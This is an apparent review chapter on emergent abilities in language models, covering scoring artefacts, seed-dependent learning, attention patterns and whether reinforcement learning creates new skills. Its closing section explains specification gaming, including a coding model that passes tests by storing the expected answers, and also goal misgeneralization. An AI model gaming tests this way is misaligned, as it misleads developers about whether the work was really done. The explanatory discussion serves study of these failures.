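Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An exact-match test gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then for an answer of *L* tokens

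exact-match accuracy ≈ *p*ᴸ

For answers five tokens long, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 more than doubles the exact-match score. The weakest model in the table would have about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test, in which case it would appear to lack the ability entirely.

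Published results for GPT-3 fit this pattern. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, these scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second model is about twice the size of the first and the third is about 13 times the size of the second, so per-digit accuracy improves fairly steadily with each doubling in size.

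Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.53 to the right one. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1, but the squared error of the probability falls smoothly, from 0.30 to 0.26 to 0.22.

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match, the jumps in performance disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a suitable score, such as counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff.

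This is strong evidence against abruptness on the tests Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored, and it suggests that developers who tracked accuracy per token could have predicted much of the improvement. It has no bearing on whether anyone programmed the abilities. Exact match is still a reasonable measure, since someone who needs a correct sum has little use for four correct digits out of five. Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming emergent abilities are impossible in language models.

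Some jumps remain when researchers change how they score the model. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two collections of exam questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, using accuracy, the probability of the right option, and squared error. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error on pretraining text had fallen below a certain level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, including whether a jump remains when the prompt changes and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

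### Success that depends on the random seed

Plots of ability against size usually show one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained many models that differed only in random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes. As the models grew, the share of successes and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common result changed suddenly.

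For example, suppose the chance of success is 35%, 45% and 55% at three successive sizes. The average improves by the same amount each time, but the most common outcome changes from failure to success at the last step. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see a jump at any of the three, or see the ability appear and then disappear.

The scoring rule does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the error on the worst token in each answer, and still found two clusters. One change really was sudden. Successful runs first appeared when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, although most runs at that size still failed. The researchers interpret this size as the minimum capacity for the task.

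Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so one experiment simulated it by retraining part of an existing model. It randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, then trained the model further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A score of zero here means that the model did not answer in the required format, so the experiment mostly shows models learning a format, which is a modest ability.

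In the most revealing experiment, the models learned to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The questions in the training data fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary regardless of the sentence's structure. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that can sing does move". The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn that can sing move?", and the shortcut gives "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

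Other sentences in the training data gave indirect hints about which rule was right. Even when 90% of these hints favoured the correct rule, models trained from different seeds learned different rules. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0%, which means they consistently applied the wrong rule. The designers had given all of them the same structure, data and objective. The objective implied that a model should learn some rule for forming questions, but which rule it learned depended on the seed.

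### Learning where to look

Attention is the mechanism by which each position in a transformer's text collects information from earlier positions, as an average weighted by how relevant each one is. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. In symbols, for one head,

output at position *i* = sum over positions *j* of *s*ᵢⱼ × *v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is a list of numbers computed at position *j*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives it. The weights for each *i* add up to 1, and the full table of them is the head's attention pattern.

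*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced several sudden improvements to changes in models' attention patterns. The study used Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. The developers of Pythia had saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Each run had 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, and ended at step 143,000.

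In the repetition task, the model sees a string that starts with 1 and ends with 8 and 9, followed by the same string without the 9. The researchers counted the ability as present when 9 was the model's most probable next token. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some random seeds never acquired the ability. At 160 million and 410 million weights, the models from all ten seeds did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, but the timing still varied from seed to seed.

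The probability of the token 9 stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is a continuous measure of a single token, neither exact-match scoring nor a pass mark can have created the jump. The rise may still have taken several hundred steps, since the researchers could not see what happened between checkpoints.

The model does the task using two of the heads that changed. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so the position of the 9 also carries the information that an 8 came just before it. A copying head can then attend from the final 8 to the position after the earlier 8 and copy the 9 from there. Either head alone would be of little use for the task, which may help explain the jump.

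To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it. They ran the same text through both and recorded the later model's attention patterns. Then they inserted these into the earlier model one head at a time, replacing the weights *s* but not the values *v*. They picked the 16 heads whose new patterns most raised the probability of 9. Inserting all 16 patterns at once recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model already had most of what it needed to give the right answer, but its heads were attending to the wrong places.

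Similar jumps appeared on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that, in a story about Mary and John, Mary receives what John gives away. On the last task, one head shifted most of its weight from "John" to "Mary".

These results are for one example per task. When the researchers tried several repetition examples, the same model learned them at different times. The sets of 16 important heads for different examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads, and in one run the overlap was barely above chance. The ability to repeat therefore seems to consist of several parts that a model acquires at different times and that share only some of their important heads.

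Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks for which they did know it. In one, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of the original bits at three particular positions are ones, and the model must discover which three positions matter. Its error stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. In one drop the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had just found the right positions for one of the new bits. Models trained with different random seeds learned the bits in different orders.

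When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right positions, the model learned the task almost immediately. The hard part was therefore finding the relevant bits, since counting the ones was easy. This became harder with more bits, and was hardest when about half of them mattered. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge, and learned the task in under 1,000 with it. With 32 bits, it could usually learn only the cases where one bit mattered or all of them did.

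A likely reason is the number of candidates. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose them all. Knowing two of the three relevant bits also doesn't help predict the answer better than chance. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal to follow, much like a program guessing a secret string that is told only whether the whole string is right.

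A second task used rows of coloured cells, in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. The pattern is simple, but longer rows made it harder for the models to find. With 512 cells, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. As in the first task, nudging the models' attention removed the delay.

Designers' choices also affected the search. Adding attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of using attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells.

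The repetition result shows that a training objective can reward an ability without guaranteeing that a model learns it. Text contains many repeated phrases, so copying lowers the prediction error for every seed, yet some small models never learned the repetition task. The effect of seeds on the models people use is less clear, because Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary tasks and models with under a billion weights, and outright failures on the repetition task disappeared by 160 million weights.

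### The order in which skills appear

Language models may acquire skills in a stable order even if the timing of each skill is partly random. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* as the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which also says that simple skills generally come before the combinations built from them. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, turning "run" into "running" and putting text into capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them.

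Researchers recorded when each model's accuracy on each task first passed 80%. They compared the orders using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64, even though some models had trained on very different data. Models learned copying early, followed by changing case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both.

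The agreement depends on the fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how long a model took to reach half or 80% of its own best score on each task, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low score without being any good at the task. That is fair, but a fixed mark is also biased, since it puts every task that a model never masters at the end. The agreement is better evidence about when skills become usable than about when models begin to learn them.

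It is also compatible with the randomness across seeds, because Liu and colleagues looked at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart (more than 9,000 training steps for Pythia). Checkpoints that far apart would often not show differences of a few thousand steps between seeds.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change over training from its accuracy on tasks that produce similar internal activity. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the researchers had to record the activity while the model was answering correctly, so they could not use this method for an ability that no model has yet.

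Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, came closer to real forecasting. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. All of them learned to copy from repeated passages between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A previous-token head formed first, and when it formed predicted when copying would begin, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 steps. The model's overall training error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe then applied his forecasting rule, without further changes, to new runs. Copying began within the predicted 300-step window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

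Howe also tried to make the rule fail by using a language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself. The head then formed even in runs where he had made copying impossible to learn, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10. It worked again when he also required early signs of copying in the model's output. Howe could make these forecasts because he already knew which part of the mechanism to watch, and his models were very small. But the forecasts show that an ability nobody programmed can appear at a time that depends on the random seed and still be predicted in each individual run.

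### The complexity-science standard

Krakauer and colleagues object that surprise and sudden improvement have little to do with emergence as scientists use the term. They require at least a new set of higher-level variables that describes a system more briefly and still predicts what it does. In their example, describing a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, whereas fluid dynamics uses a few bulk properties such as pressure and mass. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be abrupt, and sudden improvement can happen without it, as when a program starts working once someone adds its final loop.

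They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when the term applies:

- adding more components produces a new organization that allows a simpler description
- the system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into such an organization
- the system uses compressed internal representations
- it discovers new basic elements from which it can build up regularities
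- abilities learned on one task work on others

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system draws its complexity from a complex environment. Quartz is an example of the first kind, because its electrical response to pressure arises from the arrangement of its atoms, without design or training. Language models are an example of the second, because training adjusts every weight to fit a vast amount of human text. Their good performance might therefore reflect only how much that text contains, so researchers have to look inside the model to establish emergence.

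They go further and write that a property "programmed" by extensive training would hardly count as emergent. This stretches "programmed" to cover things that the objective implied but nobody stated, and the dispute about designers is over the difference between implying and stating.

By their standard, the modular-addition network is a good candidate, because rotation around five circles explains its answers far more briefly than a list of its weights. They are more doubtful about Othello-GPT. They call the evidence that it uses its internal board weak, which seems too harsh, since changing that board changed the predicted moves as expected. Their more serious doubt is that if the model works out the board from thousands of local rules, a description of how it does so might not be much simpler than the network itself. The repetition task falls somewhere in between, because "Find the earlier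 8 and copy what came next" is a short and accurate description of one success, but the important heads partly change between examples.

Emergence in this strict sense would make a system easier for its designers to understand, because they could predict its behaviour from a few variables. An ability that nobody programmed is harder to anticipate when no small set of variables describes the system's behaviour.

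## Whether later training adds abilities or draws out existing ones

After pretraining, a base model can do many things, though some only occasionally. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, and its scores on maths and programming tests can rise sharply. Researchers disagree about the source of these gains. Reinforcement learning may give the model new abilities, or it may only lead the model to use more often what it had already learned from text. In the second case, almost all of the finished model's abilities would come from pretraining, and the reward would mostly select among them.

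### Why reward needs a first success

Suppose a task consists of 20 successive choices, each with two options, and a program earns a reward only if all 20 are right. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so a program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million tries. Near misses earn nothing, as with the secret string scored only as a whole, so the reward can't guide learning until the first success. AlphaZero's self-play avoided this problem because even two very weak players sometimes beat each other.

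Language models face the same difficulty. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16, and an automatic check scores each answer 1 or 0. Training then compares the answers with each other. In the form given by Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, each answer has an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

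Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will therefore rarely learn from it. A group of 16 tries has a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁶) of containing at least one right answer. In the chain of 20 choices, random guessing would produce a right answer in about one group in 65,000.

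Pretraining changes these odds. If a pretrained model makes each of the 20 choices correctly 90% of the time, it gets the whole chain right 12% of the time, and about 87% of its groups contain a success. If training then raises its accuracy per choice to 99%, it gets the whole chain right 82% of the time. As with exact-match scores, this jump might look like a new ability, even though the model has only become more reliable at choices it usually got right already.

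In practice, a model can solve many problems after very little training. When Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights on a standard set of maths problems, the share of problems it answered correctly on every attempt rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps, and later settled at around 75%. At step 250, it failed on every attempt for only about 5% of problems.

### Giving the base model more tries

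To tell new abilities from steadier old ones, researchers let the base model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. For a single problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the chain example, the pretrained model's chance with 16 tries is 87%, higher than the trained model's 82% with one.

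In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on maths, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

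Training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve if it makes some solutions dominant and others vanish. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on seven problems in ten but lowers it to zero on the rest. The score on a single try rises from 5% to 63%, while pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries, falls from 99.9% to 70%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this, with single-try accuracy rising from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell. Restoring variety to the trained model's answers recovered only part of the loss.

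Lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern, since faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. The researchers therefore read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programming problems, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, showed the same trend.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. On a 2024 competition exam, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this evidence about the reasoning itself is thinner because they checked only two problems. They limit the conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, might change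 it.

The base model's pass@k is not a limit on what its network can learn, either. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k tested. The network could learn more, but it needed a source of solutions, in this case the stronger model.

### Rewards from a coin toss

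If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model already has, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining in maths. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but replaced the check on its answers with other rules, including a coin toss. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

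| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| About half of all answers, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from faulty rewards on a 2025 competition exam written after its training data ended, and correct rewards worked clearly better there.

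Shao and colleagues argue that rewarding answers by coin toss can strengthen whatever a model was already likely to write, because of a detail of the training algorithm GRPO. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so their effects should otherwise cancel out. To keep training stable, GRPO stops reinforcing a rise in a token's probability once the rise passes a limit, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because that would take a probability of 1.08. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones.

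Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned by writing Python code, which it did not run. With training, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. At the start, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. But the increased use of code cannot explain the whole gain. If those two accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the model's score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, whereas training with coin-toss rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

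Memorized test questions are another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and again found none on a Llama model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On a benchmark without memorized questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* adds that the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low because the usual prompt format suits it badly, so some of the improvement may have come from adapting to the format.

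*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorization account because the questions it used for training do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. But the reconstruction result concerns the test questions, so this objection does not address it. A third explanation is that strong models of any family can benefit from random rewards. The studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

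In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo 2 model strings of random tokens and rewarded its responses by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The researchers think the instruction brings out useful behaviour that the model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

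On any of these accounts, the reward gave the model no information about which answers were right. A higher score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, particularly on tests that existed before the model was trained. A random reward can draw out existing abilities, but that is no evidence that an accurate reward can do nothing more.

### New combinations of old skills

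A fairer test needs a task that pretraining cannot have covered. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 invented functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One removes vowels and another doubles every letter, so applying them in that order turns "tihess" into "thss" and then "tthhssss".

In the first stage, a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned what each function does. In the second, the researchers hid the definitions and trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only correct final strings. They tested it on combinations of functions left out of the second stage. Accuracy on three-function problems rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at once.

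Reinforcement learning on single functions had almost no effect on these longer problems. Yuan and colleagues point out that such training never rewards a model for combining skills. This may explain why, in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reward on separate maths skills usually failed at problems that needed two of them together.

They also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict its own correct answers. A model trained this way on the same two-function problems never got above 2.6% on three-function ones. So the gain did not come merely from practising on successful answers.

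With more tries per problem, the starting model caught up with the trained one on problems with one or two functions, as in Yue and colleagues' study, but fell further behind on harder problems. With five functions, the gap grew from 4 points on a single try to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies mostly used tasks that base models could already solve, where learning something new would do little to improve a model's score.

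The type of mistake changed too. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and the usual mistake was to apply one of the functions wrongly. The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basic arithmetic steps scored 17% on three-number puzzles, and 35% after reinforcement learning on strings alone. A model that didn't know these steps failed completely.

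Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found the same dependence on basic skills with questions about invented people. Each question required the model to combine a fact it had memorized with one given in the prompt, such as who a magazine's chief editor is and what that editor's business partner does for a living. Models given ordinary training on the combined questions had 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question but only 18% on those involving a new relationship. Models that first learned the two skills separately and then had reinforcement learning on combined questions did much better on new relationships. Models that had first learned only one of the skills did not generalize well.

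Cheng and colleagues describe this as creating a new skill. But after learning the skills separately, their model already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on the kind of question. Reinforcement learning therefore had many correct answers to reinforce, and on these figures alone, it could have greatly improved an ability the model already had.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, removed a family of solutions from training. They sorted solutions to Countdown arithmetic puzzles by shape, so that 9/3 + 1 has the shape A/B + C, and took out every puzzle built on that shape. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights learned to use the missing shapes correctly. The base model could already write expressions of these shapes, but hardly ever for puzzles they would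 solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model when to use them.

Some forms of solution remained hard. Among four-number solutions whose last operation is a division, the smallest model was right 77% of the time when the more complicated part of the division came first and 61% when it came last, as in 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out the bracket.

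Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had the tightest control over what a model already knew, because they pretrained a small model themselves on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. This let it solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more tries. They found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After training, it could find compact solutions in 16 tries that it had rarely found in 1,024.

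In these experiments, the researchers specified which final answers were correct. The reward indirectly favored combining steps, and the models learned to do this from their own attempts.

### Where reward adds almost nothing

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, November 2026) describes a setting in which reinforcement learning produced no such gain. The model sees three pairs of coloured grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The programming language has 119 basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a grid, and the base model could not use it at all.

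After learning from examples of single operations, Qwen3-8B found no correct program for any of 500 two-step tasks, with 512 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it still solved 1% or less with 64 tries per task. When the researchers added 100 examples of two-step programs before reinforcement learning, the model solved 20.4% of the tasks with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning then added 2.1 percentage points, but this gain disappeared when the model had 512 tries per task. Rewards for partly correct programs didn't help either.

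The results depended on the kind of examples used in training. Some two-step programs can be shortened to one step. For example, mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees. Models trained on programs that could be shortened like this solved at most 1% of two-step tasks. Models did best when trained on programs that needed both steps, shown with grids that ruled out a shorter explanation. Two collections of "two-step" examples can therefore have very different effects, and a developer who did not check for shortcuts might not know why.

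*Select and Improve* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to combine steps but could not create it. The models solved chains of problems in which each step used the previous result. Reinforcement learning improved their performance on chains of three to five steps if they had first seen two-step examples. Without those examples it had no effect, even though the models could do each step alone. The researchers note that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

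The difference may be due to the length of the first problems the models were rewarded for solving. Yuan and colleagues started with two-function problems, whereas *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts from the start. A model that manages each handover between parts 10% of the time will complete a two-part chain in one try out of ten, but a five-part chain, which has four handovers, in only one out of 10,000.

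*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this kind of explanation directly. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, starting again at 0 after 9. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, with 64 tries each.

Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but it raised the single-try success rate of the third, Gemma 3, from zero to 47.6%. Training records showed that Gemma 3 had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and those rare successes were enough for it to improve. For the other two models, 100 worked examples of combined problems made successes common enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

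| Study and starting model | Tries per problem | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, three-function problems | 1 | about 5% | about 30% |
| Qu, Qwen3, single operations only | 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Qu, Gemma 3, single operations only | 64 | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qu, Qwen3, with 100 combined examples | 64 | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Ma and Anand, single operations only | 64 | 0% | at most 1% |
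| Ma and Anand, with 100 two-step examples | 64 | 20.4% | about 22.5% |

Much of the disagreement follows from how often the starting model succeeds across a group of attempts. If it never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. If it can solve nearly every problem given enough tries, reinforcement learning can make it more reliable, but few problems remain for it to learn to solve. Between these extremes, rewarding rare successes can teach the model a habit that also works on harder problems, including some that it would practically never have solved before training.

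This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qu's Qwen3 model and Ma and Anand's better-prepared one started with similar scores and ended with very different ones. One likely reason is that what a model learns from solving one problem helps more with other problems in some tasks than in others. Qu, like Yuan and colleagues, told the model which operations to apply and in what order, so learning to carry out operations one after another helps with every problem. Ma and Anand's model had to discover which operations were involved. With 119 to choose from, finding the right pair for one task may help little with the next.

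Ma and Anand point to pretraining as the explanation. Their base model had no ability in the grid language, so it had nothing from pretraining to draw on. Yuan and colleagues' functions had meaningless names, but the model had presumably seen plenty of text about removing vowels and about applying one function to the result of another. Countdown fits both explanations, because it also requires a search, but among only four operations, all familiar from ordinary text. Nobody has yet varied the amount of search and the familiarity of the operations separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

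### One vector for every input

Developers also adapt models by training them on labelled examples, which raises the same question without involving reward. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked how much such training has to change. Their comparison was with LoRA, a standard method that adds a small trainable correction to each of a model's tables of weights. The effect of a LoRA correction can vary with the input. They replaced it with a "shift adapter", which leaves all the weights alone and adds a fixed list of numbers, or vector, at each layer:

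new activity = old activity + *b*

Training sets *b* for each layer, and *b* then stays the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy was 62.0% before adaptation, 74.5% with LoRA and 74.6% with the shift adapter. Retraining all the weights gave 71.8%. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter had about 40,000 adjustable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million.

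A constant can have such a large effect because later layers combine it with activity that depends on the input. Suppose a unit subtracts 10 from its input *x* and turns negative results into zero. If *x* is always between 0 and 10, the unit always outputs zero. Adding a constant 10 to the input makes the unit output *x* instead. The constant contains no information about any particular input, but it switches on a computation that the weights already allowed.

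Gröger and colleagues conclude that base models already have the expertise these tasks need, and that adaptation only has to draw it out. They explain the improvements RandOpt found by changing weights at random the same way. This explanation is plausible for the 17 tests, because any difference between the answers to two questions has to come from the original weights.

They also separated what LoRA had learned into a part common to all inputs and a part that varied between them. On the 17 tests, the common part alone kept 85% of the gain, and the varying part alone kept 61%. The two parts therefore overlap, so the 85% does not measure how much of the ability was there before the LoRA training.

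The two most informative tasks, a letter cipher and a lookup table of words, used arbitrary rules that no model could have learned in pretraining. On these tasks, the common part kept 74% of the gain, the smallest share for any kind of task. It kept 92% for rules that the base model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of a text.

Even 74% is a lot for rules that the base model could not know, and the shift adapter learned them as well as LoRA did. A constant vector must therefore be able to store new information, and 40,000 numbers are more than enough for a small table. So even when a constant is enough for a task, the model may not have been able to do that task already. For the arbitrary rules, Gröger and colleagues attribute the table to adaptation and the ability to use one to the base model.

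## How a system can learn a goal other than the intended one

When an agent (a program that acts step by step in some environment) reaches a coin and earns 10 points, reinforcement learning makes the actions that led there more likely in similar situations. The agent receives only the number, with no reason attached. The designers may have meant to reward touching the coin, but an agent that was heading for the place where the coin lay, or just running in the right direction, would have earned the same 10 points.

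Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", contrary to the common picture of reward as something an agent comes to pursue for its own sake. If a robot earns a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that recognized the trash and moved the robot towards it, and those computations determine what it pursues in a new situation. Turner also predicts that trained agents will not primarily value the reward signal itself. This is less certain for language models, because their pretraining text discusses reward and AI systems that seek it. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reasoning about seeking reward that the models have already learned.

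Training can separate two goals only in situations where they earn different rewards. For agents that always achieve what they aim at,

average reward lost by the wrong goal = *q* × *d*

where *q* is the share of training situations in which the goals conflict, and *d* is the average loss in those situations. If *q* is zero, the loss is zero however long training lasts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Inductive bias and chance then decide which goal the agent learns.

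### Three routes to an unintended goal

Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies a flawed measure of the intended goal without achieving the goal itself. If developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a fixed set of tests, the model can earn the full reward with a program that only stores the expected answers.

In goal misgeneralization, the measure is right, but the system learns a wrong goal that scored just as well during training. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress the contrast with cases where the measure itself is flawed in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that applying the original measure to the unwanted behaviour can distinguish the two. The program with the stored answers still gets full marks, whereas an agent that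 runs past a coin scores nothing.

An instrumental goal is an outcome that a system pursues because it helps the system reach another goal, as when an agent fetches a key to open a door. Instrumental goals can cause trouble even if the measure and the main goal are both right, because pursuing them may have side effects that the designers never considered.

### The coin at the end of the level

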